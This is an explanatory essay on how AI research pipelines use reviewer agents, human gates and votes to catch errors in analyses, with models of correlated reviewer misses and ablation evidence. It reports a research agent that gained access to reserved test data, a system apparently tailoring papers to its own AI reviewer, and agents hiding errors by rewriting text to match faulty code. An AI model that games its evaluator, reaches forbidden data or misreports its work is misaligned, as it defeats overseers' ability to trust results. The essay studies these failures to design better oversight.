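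The code reviewer grades a finding as a blocker if the estimates are wrong, as major if it affects some of the estimates or their interpretation, and otherwise as minor. For every blocker and major finding, the worker must either fix the code or rebut the finding in writing, with evidence. The worker then reruns whatever the fixes affect and logs its response to each finding. The reviewer examines the fixes and rebuttals, and the gate opens only when no blocker is left. Until then, nobody is supposed to read the results. The reviewer is not allowed to edit the script, so it never checks its own work.

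Across ten published studies, the reviewers recorded five blockers and 41 major findings, and no study needed more than one round of fixes. Two of the errors they found would have produced plausible numbers. In one, the worker had labelled an invalid procedure a randomisation test. In the other, it had built a *placebo test*, an analysis that should find no effect, but had let the real effect leak into it. The reviewer assigned to the code caught both, although they are arguably errors of method. The small number of rounds could mean that the workers repaired everything quickly or that the reviewers overlooked problems.

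Gao and Xiao also settle most questions of method before the worker writes the script. The agent that judges validity must name the procedure for calculating p-values before any estimate exists, and the code reviewer later checks that the script follows it. For the main result, the written criteria rule out any analysis that treats observations as independent when the treatment was assigned to whole groups of them. This would cover the laboratory's mistake of counting each cell as a separate subject when the diagnosis belongs to the person.

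The quality of an early ruling on the method depends on the agent that makes it. When Gao and Xiao reran the whole system with another company's model, the two versions reached the same main verdict on six of the ten studies. In three of the other four, they differed because the models had chosen different procedures for the p-values. For two of those three, a third model endorsed none of the procedures on offer.

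### Two rounds in the laboratory

The laboratory's study shows how much the decision rule matters. In the first round, the worker submits the table with 700 rows and a t-test on individual cells. The code reviewer reports that the join added 100 rows. The methodology reviewer reports that the study has 12 subjects but the test treats every cell as a separate subject. Both findings are correct, and the reviewers call both blocking. The worker removes the repeated IDs, averages each subject's cells and compares the six averages in one group with the six in the other. The t statistic is now about 1.2, which is no evidence of a difference.

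In the second round, the code reviewer repeats the row-count comparison that exposed the bad join. It sees 600 rows go in and 12 come out, reports as a blocking problem that the script discards 98% of the measurements, and suggests running the test on all 600 rows. This time the objection is wrong, because every measurement contributes to one of the averages. Following the suggestion would bring back the t of 4.0 and an apparently strong result. The methodology reviewer has no complaints.

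Under the **any blocking finding** rule, a single serious objection forces a revision. This works well in the first round. In the second, the worker has to respond even to a mistaken finding, and the easiest way is to do what the reviewer suggests.

Gao and Xiao's right of reply lets the worker answer the reviewer's criticism with strong evidence. The worker could shuffle the diagnoses among the 12 people and show that the test on cells still comes out significant more than half the time, while the test on averages does so only about 5% of the time. But a worker that treats every criticism as an instruction will never produce this rebuttal.

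**Agreement.** A rule that counts only findings raised by both reviewers would discard the mistaken objection. It would also have discarded both real errors in the first round, since each reviewer reported only the error in its own area. Agreement is therefore a poor rule for dual validation. It is better suited to an arrangement like CMIP-Forge's, where both reviewers are responsible for everything.

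Agreement is also worth little if the reviewers have read each other's findings first. In a pilot study, Gao and Xiao had 150 agents analyse the same stock-market data and then showed them the five reports with the highest ratings. Many agents switched methods. On the question of trading volume, 87% of those who had measured it in dollars changed to counting shares, while 68% of those who had counted shares changed to dollars. The same evidence can hardly have justified both changes. Reviewers might converge in the same way, so an aggregator that counts votes should collect them before the reviewers see each other's reports.

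**Score threshold.** A loop could also ask reviewers for scores and pass any analysis whose average is above a set threshold. *AI-Researcher* (Tang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses similar scores, but to evaluate completed work rather than to control revisions. One agent measures the share of required functions that the code implements, and another rates the finished paper from −3 to 3 against a human-written paper on the same subject.

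Suppose each of the laboratory's reviewers gives a score from 1 to 4. In the second round, the code reviewer gives 1 because of the "lost" rows and the methodology reviewer gives 4, so the average is 2.5. If the worker had repaired the join but kept the t-test on cells, the code reviewer would have given 4 and the methodology reviewer 1, and the average would again have been 2.5. No threshold on the average can separate these two analyses, even though the first is right and the second is wrong.

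**Adjudicator.** An arbiter like JFC's could in principle get both rounds right by accepting the two real findings, each raised by one reviewer, and rejecting the mistaken one after examining the analysis. To reject the mistaken finding, it would have to distinguish averaging from discarding, which the code reviewer failed to do.

SciDER's approval agent checks a criticism against the files, but that is not always enough to tell whether the criticism is right. Here the agent would confirm from the workspace that the table shrinks from 600 rows to 12, but the code reviewer drew the wrong conclusion from that fact, so the agent has to judge the reasoning as well. If the reviewer had instead claimed that the duplicate rows were still there, the agent could have refuted the claim from the files alone. The best rule overall depends on how often reviewers miss real errors and how often they report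 errors that don't exist.

### When the loop stops

All of these loops can end in approval, but a designer also has to decide what happens if the reviewers don't approve. SciDER allows two retries, so an analysis can have three versions. If the laboratory ran its study under that limit, the first version would contain both errors and the second would be correct. After the mistaken objection, a compliant worker would use its last retry to restore the t-test on cells. The methodology reviewer might well object again, but the worker could not revise the analysis a third time.

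Lin and colleagues do not explain what happens to work that is still unapproved at that point, or which version the system keeps. Keeping the latest version, the obvious default, would be wrong here. The system could instead stop and send a person the versions, the reviews and a specific question, in this case whether the test should use 12 averages or 600 cells. Someone who knows the field could answer that in a minute.

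JFC has a soft and a hard cap on iterations to prevent endless loops, and its phases typically pass after one or two iterations. Moreno and colleagues chose the caps and the make-up of the review panel by rule of thumb. They suggest testing different settings systematically, since extra rounds might improve an analysis but also take time and money. A cap limits the spending, but the analysis may still be wrong when the loop reaches it.

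Sometimes the right decision is to return to an earlier version of the work. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that records every action and saves checkpoints, so that its users can restore an earlier state. *Audit agents*, which work outside the research process and can search its full record, found that the system had gained access to the test data, which are reserved for measuring how well the final model works. The team located the round responsible, restored a checkpoint from before it, closed the loophole and repeated the affected research. Another revision would not have been enough, because later choices might already have depended on the test data. In the laboratory, checkpoints would likewise let someone return to the second version.

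### A human decision before the full data

JFC also stops for a person when its agents agree. It has one *human gate* just before the agents examine the full data. A human gate is a point where the pipeline halts until a human approves.

The position follows a practice that particle physicists call *blinding*. They hide the data in the signal region, where the effect they are looking for would appear, until they have decided how to analyse them. An analyst who can see the result may stop looking for mistakes once it looks right, or keep adjusting the method while it looks wrong.

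JFC reveals the data in stages. The agents first work with artificial data generated from the theory's predictions. They also add a signal of known size to this data and check that the analysis recovers the signal. Next they run the analysis on a random 10% of the real data from the signal region. If reviewers approve that stage, the pipeline halts.

The human then receives a summary of the analysis, the main results from the 10% sample, the arbiter's verdict, the number of iterations, any leftover B and C findings, and a checklist of seven conditions. The conditions include a validated model of the background, a stable statistical fit, recovery of the planted signal and a draft that is nearly ready to publish. The person has three options:

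- **Approve**, and the agents analyse the full data.
- **Request changes**, and the agents revise the work, go through review again and return to the gate.
- **Halt**, and the pipeline stops until someone has dealt with the stated concern.

Moreno and colleagues put the decision here because it is the last point at which a person can criticise the method without being influenced by the result. By then the analysis is complete, and there is enough real data to expose gross failures. Their broader principle is that software can carry out and review the analysis, but a scientist should decide when to look at the result.

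The method can still change after the gate. In JFC's Higgs boson analysis, the first fit to unblinded data gave a signal strength of 0.34, where the standard theory predicts 1. The agent traced the low value to an arbitrary assumption about one of the backgrounds, replaced it with a measurement, and got 1.20. The change was well justified, and both values are compatible with the theory because their uncertainties are above 1. But the agent made the change after seeing a disappointing result, and nobody can know whether it would have questioned the assumption if the first fit had given 1. A reviewer or the human at the gate could have objected to the assumption before unblinding, when nobody knew which way correcting it would move the result.

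The checklist also has a weakness, because it mostly reports what the agents concluded. If every reviewer had missed the laboratory's pseudoreplication, every item could show a pass. To catch the error, the person would have to ask how many people were in the study.

The 10% sample would not work for the laboratory study either. Collisions are independent, so a tenth of the data has about 3.2 (√10) times the statistical uncertainty of the full set and reveals little about the final answer. A tenth of the laboratory's cells is five from each person. With an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the variance of one person's average is 0.36σ² with five cells and 0.216σ² with 50, so the standard error is only about 1.3 times larger and the sample would nearly reveal the result. A better way to blind this study is to show the human the complete analysis with the diagnoses shuffled among the 12 people.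 The human can then see the sample size, the averaging and the choice of test without seeing the answer.

DiscoveryAgent involves people much more often. After each round of research, a scientist can question an audit agent about what the system has done and then choose, edit or replace the next hypothesis. Queen and colleagues want experts to apply their judgment to the direction of the research while agents do the analyses. The scientist can abandon a bad line of work early, whereas JFC's supervisor first sees the analysis when it is almost finished. However, the scientist chooses each next step knowing the results so far, which JFC withholds until its human has approved the method.

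## Theory: what a second reviewer and a further round can add

A second reviewer helps only by catching errors the first one missed. How often that happens depends on how good each reviewer is and on whether the two tend to miss the same things.

### When both reviewers miss an error

Suppose an analysis contains an error. Let X₁ be 1 if the first reviewer misses it and 0 otherwise, and define X₂ the same way for the second reviewer. The averages of X₁ and X₂ over many errors are the reviewers' miss rates, m₁ and m₂. A reviewer's *recall*, the share of real errors it reports, is 1 minus its miss rate. The product X₁X₂ is 1 only when both reviewers miss the error, so its average is the chance that an error gets past both.

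The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance. The covariance is the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations, and a variable that is 1 with probability m has standard deviation √(m(1 − m)). So

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

If each reviewer misses an error with probability 0.3 and their misses are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the chance that both miss it is 0.09. If ρ = 0.5, the chance is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195. The second reviewer then catches 35% of the errors the first one missed, whereas an independent reviewer would catch 70%.

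Running two reviewers separately does not make ρ zero. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) proved this for methods of finding software faults. It gives each fault its own difficulty, which is the chance that a method fails to find it. Suppose half of all errors are easy and a reviewer misses each with a 10% chance, while the other half are hard and it misses each with a 50% chance. The average miss rate is 30%. Two separate runs both miss 1% of the easy errors and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% overall, compared with 9% if every error had a 30% chance of being missed. The extra 4 points are the variance of the difficulty. An error that the first run misses is probably a hard one, so the second run is more likely to miss it too.

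### Specialists

For two different methods, Littlewood and colleagues replace the variance with the covariance between the two sets of difficulties. The covariance can be negative, because one method may be strong where the other is weak. They thought a negative covariance was more plausible for fault-finding methods than for separately written programs.

The theoretical argument for dual validation is that the two reviewers tend to miss different errors. Suppose half of all errors are implementation errors and half are methodological. The code reviewer misses 10% of the implementation errors and 90% of the methodological ones, and the methodology reviewer does the reverse, so each misses 50% overall. If misses are independent within each error type, the two specialists would jointly miss only 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of errors, while two copies of the code reviewer would jointly miss 41%. Two independent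 generalists who each miss 50% would jointly miss 25%. The specialists' 9% corresponds to a correlation of ρ = −0.64 between their misses.

But almost all of that gain comes from covering more kinds of error. The methodology reviewer alone misses 10% of the methodological errors and the pair misses 9%, so the code reviewer hardly helps with those. If the methodology reviewer overlooks the pseudoreplication in the 12-person study, the code reviewer will probably not catch it. An effective second check of the method requires a second methodology reviewer, and then the correlation between the two methodology reviewers' misses matters again.

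### The cost to sound work

Reviewers also object to sound analyses. Suppose each reviewer wrongly blocks 20% of them, and a single objection is enough to block. Two independent reviewers both approve a sound analysis 0.8² = 64% of the time, so they block 36% of sound work. Three block 49%. Specialists don't avoid this problem, since each can raise false alarms in its own area.

Two reviewers block less sound work when their false alarms are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the pair blocks 28% of it. Correlated reviewers behave more like a single reviewer, so the second adds fewer extra catches and fewer extra false alarms.

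The table shows what these rates imply for 100 analyses, 10 of which contain one serious error each. A reviewer misses such an error 30% of the time. A faulty analysis counts as blocked only if a reviewer finds the actual error.

| | One reviewer | Two, ρ = 0 | Two, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty analyses blocked, out of 10 | 7 | 9.1 | 8.05 |
| Sound analyses blocked, out of 90 | 18 | 32.4 | 25.2 |

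With either correlation, the second reviewer wrongly blocks about seven more sound analyses for each additional faulty one it stops. If 50 of the 100 analyses were faulty, two independent reviewers would stop 10.5 more faulty analyses than one reviewer and wrongly block 8 more sound ones. A second reviewer is therefore much more worthwhile when the worker is often wrong, as it still is on long tasks like those in BixBench3.

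### Programs that fail together

Software engineers faced the question of independence long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the programs vote on each output. The promised reliability depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

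Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each version had passed 200 random tests, all 27 were run on the same million inputs. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 expected if the programs failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

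About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For instance, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer overlooked the second case. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' understanding of geometry, since the specification was clear, and a reviewer with the same gap would have approved the code.

The experiment used only one small problem, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that N-version programming was useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused them of misstating it.

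Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) found the same result in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* when they gave the same specification to AI agents. They tested 48 programs, written in three languages by five agent systems. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs computed the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them, as the specification required. This mistake appeared across languages and agent systems.

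Voting still helped on average by removing mistakes that only one program made, but it left the shared ones. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three, which Ron and colleagues count as strong evidence for the technique. But more than half of that 387 comes from one program with 10,469 failures, which two good programs outvote. At the 95th percentile, voting only reduced failures from 429 to 419.

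Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured the benefit of majority voting across 12 models and 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and 24% when all five programs came from one model. Varying the prompt barely changed which tests the programs failed, and failures overlapped more on edge cases.

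That result may not apply to JFC, even though its reviewers are one model with different instructions. Nogueira and colleagues varied only how they asked for the program: plainly, with step-by-step reasoning, or with a request for something unconventional. The job stayed the same, whereas JFC gives its reviewers different jobs.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Different models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, against the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same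 trend with a measure that also accounts for the probability each model gives each answer.

The 60% is the chance that two models give the same answer when both are wrong, while ρ measures how strongly their errors fall on the same questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured ρ directly by having models judge which of two responses was better and comparing their verdicts with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. With error rates of 8%, the formula gives a 4.8% chance that two such judges are both wrong, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent. Ten judges built from smaller open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had a correlation of only 0.21 but made many more errors.

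The correlation also limits what a large panel is worth. Researchers often convert n correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

The denominator is the design effect from the 12-person study, with judges in place of cells. Counting nine correlated judges as nine independent votes is another case of pseudoreplication. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 judges was also worth about 2.6 independent votes.

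Using models from different companies does not reliably reduce the correlation between them. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, a useful reduction. Hossain and colleagues found essentially no reduction among their frontier judges, with correlations of 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Pairing a Claude model with a GPT model, as CMIP-Forge does, may therefore add little independence.

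A weaker reviewer might add more than a second frontier reviewer. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between frontier and open-weight judges. By the formula, a frontier judge with an 8% error rate and an open-weight judge with a 34% error rate are both wrong about 3.6% of the time, less often than two frontier judges. But a reviewer that is wrong a third of the time would raise many false objections. Majority voting doesn't solve this, since the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges.

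All of these judges were choosing between answers they were given. A reviewer agent has to notice problems that nobody has pointed out, and its ρ could be higher or lower. If values between 0.2 and 0.6 do carry over, two reviewers who each miss 30% of errors would both miss 13% to 22% of them. A second reviewer would still be worth having, but would help less than if the two missed errors independently, in which case both would miss only 9%.

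The reviewer's errors can also be correlated with the worker's. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. Kim and colleagues describe a mechanism in which a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer. The errors left in an AI-generated analysis are ones the worker did not notice, so a reviewer that resembles the worker will probably miss a larger share of them than of a random set of errors.

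### Further rounds

Another review round gives the reviewers a new chance to find old errors, but it also gives the worker a new chance to introduce some. Let D(t) be the average number of errors left after t rounds. If each round finds and correctly fixes a share c of them, and the revisions introduce h new ones, then

$$D(t+1) = (1-c)\,D(t) + h$$

If an analysis starts with four errors, and each round fixes half of the remaining errors (c = 0.5) and adds 0.3 new ones on average (h = 0.3), the expected count falls to 2.3 after one round, 1.45 after two and 1.03 after three. It approaches 0.6, where each round fixes as many errors as it adds, because half of 0.6 is 0.3. In general, the limit is h/c, and the distance from it is multiplied by 1 − c each round.

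Further rounds cannot reduce the average number of errors below the limit. Lowering h to 0.15 would halve the limit, while raising c to 0.75 would lower it to 0.4. An analysis that starts below the limit gets worse. With an average of 0.2 errors at the start, the same loop raises the average to 0.4 after one round and 0.5 after two. This also applies to the 36% of sound analyses that two reviewers wrongly block, because revision has no errors to fix but can introduce new ones.

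*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) has an equation of the same form for a model that repeatedly corrects its own answers:

$$\text{Acc}_t = \text{Upp} - \alpha^t(\text{Upp} - \text{Acc}_0)$$

Accuracy starts at Acc₀ and approaches a ceiling, Upp, at a speed set by α. This equation follows if each round turns a wrong answer right with probability a and a right answer wrong with probability b. The ceiling is then a/(a + b), which is about 86% if a is 0.3 and b is 0.05.

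Constant rates are a simplification. Early rounds probably remove the easiest errors, so c should fall over time. New errors come from edits, so a round with no findings should add none, and a round with a long list of objections could add more than average.

### Errors that no reviewer can see

Both models change if some errors are invisible to every reviewer. Suppose that 20% of errors are invisible and that each reviewer misses 12.5% of the rest, so each still misses 30% overall. Two reviewers together then miss 21% of errors, and ten together miss 20%. If misses were independent, ten reviewers together would miss fewer than one error in 100,000.

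Kohli's data suggest that such errors exist. The nine judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. Some of the 51 may be disputable, because Kohli deliberately included items that people disagree about and treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct.

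Invisible errors raise the limit that the total approaches over repeated rounds. If one of the four starting errors is invisible, the other three approach 0.6 and the total approaches 1.6. The result is worse if revisions also introduce invisible errors. If 0.1 of the 0.3 new errors per round are invisible, the total falls from 4 to 2.8, 2.25, 2.03 and 1.96, and then rises to 1.98 and 2.04. It keeps rising, eventually by nearly 0.1 per round, because nothing removes the invisible errors. Meanwhile, the visible errors decline towards 0.4, so the reviewers report fewer and fewer real problems and the loop seems to be converging on a clean analysis.

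The laboratory's pseudoreplication could be an error of this kind, which is a reason to make a check like shuffling the diagnoses mandatory.

### Who monitors the monitor

These formulas are of little use without the miss rates, which a reviewer's approvals don't reveal. A reviewer who approves everything may be seeing only sound work or may be missing the errors. Hiring someone to check the reviewer raises the same question about the checker. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) offers an economist's solution to this problem.

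In a 2010 working version, Rahman uses a restaurant to illustrate how to motivate a checker whose work nobody checks. The owner, Ann, pays Bob to count the till every night and report any mismatch with the bills. She has no time to check his work. If she pays a bonus for mismatches, he can invent them, and if she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to count. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob has to count to know which report will earn his wage.

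If Ann tests Bob by taking money on 10% of nights, he can report "no mismatch" every night without counting and still collect 90% of his pay. Counting earns him only the other 10%, which has to be worth the effort. The rarer the tests, the more Ann must pay for a correct report, and Rahman acknowledges that real payments have limits.

Rahman's general result is that the monitor doesn't need a second monitor. Suppose Bob takes a shortcut. If it could ever change what he reports, Ann can design a test and a payment that discourage it. If it could never change his reports, whatever anyone else does, he still catches everything that proper counting would, and Ann can let him take it. He might then take a further shortcut, but with a finite number of options this must eventually stop.

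The scheme fails if someone tells Bob which nights are tests. In *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, Strulovici (2021) considered guardians who watch each other in a chain, where neighbours can make corrupt deals to avoid punishment. He found that no one will guard the guardians if rewards and punishments are limited.

Rahman's secret tests carry over to reviewer agents, but the payments don't carry over directly because the agents aren't paid. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, make the connection to Rahman and test AI reviewers of economics papers on known errors. A reviewer should also see analyses known to be sound, the counterpart of Ann's ordinary nights, to measure how often it objects for no reason. About 100 planted errors would also give a rough estimate of ρ. Two reviewers who each miss 30 of them should have about 9 misses in common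 if they are independent and about 20 if ρ is 0.5.

Bob knows how to count, and Ann only has to get him to make the effort, but a reviewer that accepts a t-test on 600 cells may have read every line carefully and not know that this is pseudoreplication. A planted case would expose this, but only if the test designer thinks to include one. If the designer is another language model, it may have the same gap in its knowledge.

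## Controlled experiments: removing reviewers and giving false criticism

K-Dense Analyst scored 29.2% on BixBench, a set of questions about real biological datasets, while its underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18.3%. BixBench is a different test from BixBench3. The model on its own lacked much besides reviewers, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to reviewers alone.

Li and colleagues saved the data files in K-Dense Analyst's sandbox, where its coding agent could analyse them. The model on its own and GPT-5, which scored 22.9%, received as much of the data as fitted into their prompts and had to answer without running any code. In one worked example, six questions called for logistic regressions on clinical trial data. K-Dense Analyst got all six right and GPT-5 got one. Fitting a regression takes a lot of arithmetic, so running code could explain this gap even without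 any review.

Li and colleagues anticipate the objection that the comparison is unfair, and reply that the gap proves scientific analysis needs agents. I think the gap suggests that scientific analysis needs working code. To measure what the reviewers add, they would have had to run the same system, including the sandbox, without the reviewers, and they report no such run.

### The leading system has no separate reviewer

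Scores on BixBench have risen a lot since then. *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (DeepAutonomy Team, 2026) reports a score of 82.4% for the team's own system, Bioinfoysis. GPT Rosalind scored 75.1%, and general-purpose agents built on GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.2 reached about 73%. These scores are not strictly comparable with K-Dense Analyst's 29.2%, because they come from a version with 205 questions and Li and colleagues used one with 296.

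Bioinfoysis has no separate reviewer. It divides the work among a coordinator, a planner, a researcher, a coder and a reporter. The planner reads each result before assigning the next step, and can change the rest of the plan. Deterministic checks confirm that the files the coder reports exist. The leaderboard gives only scores for the other leading systems, so it doesn't show whether any of them use reviewers. A system can evidently do well on BixBench without dual validation, but reviewers might still improve it.

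BixBench may also be a poor test of a methodology reviewer. The DeepAutonomy Team found that some official answers depend on choices in the original analysis that aren't stated in the question, such as which samples to exclude. A reviewer that led the worker to use a better method could therefore lower the score.

The team did remove other parts of Bioinfoysis one at a time, which is called an *ablation*. With GPT-5.4 as the model, the full system scored 79.0%. Fixing the plan in advance lowered the score to 72.2%, and removing the library of written procedures, which the team calls skills, lowered it to 42.4%.

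That last figure is a reason to be careful with ablations. The general-purpose agent built on GPT-5.4 scored about 73%, so Bioinfoysis without its skills did far worse than an agent that was never designed to have them. Removing a part, such as a reviewer, can break a system built around it, and the drop in score then overstates how much the part adds.

### A pipeline with its reviewers removed

In *Closing the empirical loop*, Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025) describe a system that designs psychology experiments, recruits participants online, analyses their data and writes papers. To show that review matters, they removed the review agents from one stage at a time and reran a study three times for each stage.

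Without reviewers for the methods, one of three runs failed completely, and the same happened without reviewers for the write-up. Without reviewers for the analysis, one run failed completely and another produced an incomplete paper. Without reviewers for the figures, no run failed completely, but two of the three papers were incomplete.

The analyses that finished are more informative about silent errors. Without the analysis reviewer, the system used a much smaller sample. It also ran a separate regression for each angle in a mental rotation task, although Wehr and colleagues considered a single nested model more suitable. The separate regressions are a methodological error, and neither they nor the smaller sample would necessarily produce an error message. Without the methods reviewer, the system made fewer checks of its statistical assumptions.

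Three runs per stage can establish very little. If one of three runs fails, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate extends from about 1% to 91%. The experiment also lacked a matched group of runs with the reviewers in place. The nearest substitute is a separate test in which Wehr and colleagues reran one study five times with the full system and reached the same broad conclusions each time. Together, the two tests include 17 runs, and all three complete failures were among the 12 that lacked a reviewer. If reviewers made no difference and the failures occurred at random across the 17 runs, all three would be among those 12 about 32% of the time.

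It is also unclear whether removing the analysis reviewer caused the statistical mistakes. Human experts who assessed the full system's papers criticised one of them for unnecessary correlations, calculated separately for each rotation angle. This closely resembles the mistake that Wehr and colleagues attribute to the missing reviewer, but it occurred with every reviewer in place.

Four of the seven researchers work for Explore Science, the company that owns the system. The researchers have published the outputs of all these runs, so others can check their descriptions of them.

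### Ratings from another AI

Other ablations involve more runs but mostly measure something other than correctness. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to improve on published machine-learning methods and writes papers about the results. An AI reviewer called ScholarPeer rates each draft. If the rating is too low, other agents run more experiments to answer the criticism and revise the paper.

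Nam and colleagues compared 49 papers after zero, one and two rounds of revision guided by ScholarPeer's comments. ScholarPeer's acceptance rate rose from 47% to 80% and then to 94%. They also submitted the papers to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had no part in the revisions. Its acceptance rate rose from 49% to 73.5% after the first round, then fell to 69.4% after the second. The fall was only two papers and could easily be chance. Still, the second round produced a clear gain only with ScholarPeer, as one would expect if the system was adapting its papers to what ScholarPeer tends to accept.

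The first round's gain looks more genuine, since both reviewers gave higher ratings. But both are AI systems reading a paper, and a paper can become more persuasive without becoming more correct. If the laboratory with 12 people had kept its t-test on 600 cells and added figures and robustness checks, both ratings might still have gone up.

A second ablation of ScientistTwo comes closer to measuring correctness. An audit compared each paper's description of its method with the code. In the version without any agents to correct problems, the two matched in only 39 of 50 papers, even though rerunning the code reproduced the reported scores in all 50. A reviewer who only reran the code would therefore have missed the mismatches in the other 11. When Nam and colleagues added an agent to correct mismatches, the description matched the code in all 49 papers, compared with 38 of 49 without it.

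This is the best evidence from these ablations that a separate agent can remove implementation errors. However, an agent can remove a mismatch by rewriting the paper to fit the code. In the laboratory's case, changing "600 cells" to "700 cells" would make the paper agree with the faulty join. The audit also can't detect a methodological error, because a paper that describes a t-test on individual cells matches code that runs one.

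Lin and colleagues partly credit SciDER's results to its cycles of trial, criticism and revision, but they never tested it without the critic. They did test it without the data analysis module, and its scores on two groups of data-analysis tasks fell by 0.24 and 0.15. The full system averages about 0.35 at best, so these drops are large. SciDER therefore does benefit from examining the data before it writes the experiment code.

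### More layers, more approvals

In *AstroReview*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested additional layers of review against known answers. They took the abstracts of 13,411 successful proposals to use the Hubble Space Telescope and made a degraded copy of each. A program deleted some sentences, shuffled the rest and replaced precise details with vague phrases. The reviewer was supposed to accept the originals and reject the copies.

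| | Originals accepted | Copies rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 79.8% | 58.5% | 69.1% |
| Two reviewers and a meta-reviewer | 80.5% | 48.2% | 64.3% |
| The same, plus a check of the reviews | 87.1% | 46.7% | 66.9% |

Wang and colleagues emphasise the 87% in the last row, but the full system also accepted more than half of the degraded copies, and the single reviewer had the best average. The extra layers mainly made the system more willing to approve. Wang and colleagues note that a degraded abstract can still describe worthwhile science, so accepting one is not always a mistake. Their reviewer also ran on Qwen-2.5-72B, an old model by 2026 standards. The experiment still shows why designers have to measure approvals of bad work separately from approvals of good work.

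They also let an authoring agent revise proposals in response to a reviewer's comments. The acceptance rate rose from about 33% to 99% after one revision. The AI reviewer that wrote the comments also made these decisions, so the 99% measures how often the authoring agent satisfied that reviewer. A telescope committee might still have rejected the proposals. The improvement is even harder to interpret because the average numerical score fell by almost a full point during that revision, although Wang and colleagues conclude that the revised proposals score higher.

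Wang and colleagues observed that when a reviewer did not point to the exact passage that was wrong, the authoring agent often changed unrelated sections, and sometimes text that had been correct. They therefore required reviewers to cite the passage. JFC similarly requires each finding to point to a file or figure.

### Missing problems and inventing them

Additional review can also produce more objections than the evidence supports. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review*, measured this separately from missed problems. They define an *omission* as a serious problem that a review fails to raise or leaves unsettled, and *overcritique* as a serious allegation that the review should have dropped or narrowed.

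They started with E3, an AI reviewer designed to find as many problems as possible. For a fair comparison with their own system, EquiReview-R, they also ran E3 with about three times as many model calls. All three reviewed the same 271 papers on AI.

| | Model calls per paper | Papers with an omission | Papers with overcritique | Objections per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E3 | 8.0 | 14.4% | 15.5% | 17.6 |
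| E3 with more calls | 23.7 | 13.7% | 17.3% | 21.9 |
| EquiReview-R | 23.5 | 12.5% | 8.1% | 12.9 |

Tripling E3's calls removed omissions from about two papers and added overcritique to about five. EquiReview-R used the same amount of computation differently. It first re-examines every objection on the list, recording the strongest evidence for and against it and what would settle the question. It then keeps, narrows, merges or drops the objection. It looks for missed problems only after that, once without seeing the list and once with it, to find aspects of the paper that no objection covers. Finally, it decides whether to stop, continue or leave the matter to a human.

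Removing the re-examination step raised overcritique from 8.1% to 14.2%. Removing either search raised omissions to about 17%. The steps therefore seem to reduce different kinds of failure, and a designer who only asks for "more thorough" review can't expect both to decline.

Zhang and colleagues also inserted problems into papers and prepared matching versions without them. EquiReview-R found 95.8% of the inserted problems and raised a false objection to 3.3% of the clean versions. E3 with more calls found slightly more of the problems (96.7%) but raised false objections to more than three times as many clean versions (10.8%).

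The main weakness is that three GPT-5.6 models decided which objections were valid and serious, and models from one family may make the same mistakes. The two primary judges agreed less about whether a problem was serious (0.52) than about whether it was valid (0.74). The reviewers also read only the papers. With the code and data, they could settle more objections, but they would also have more to misread.

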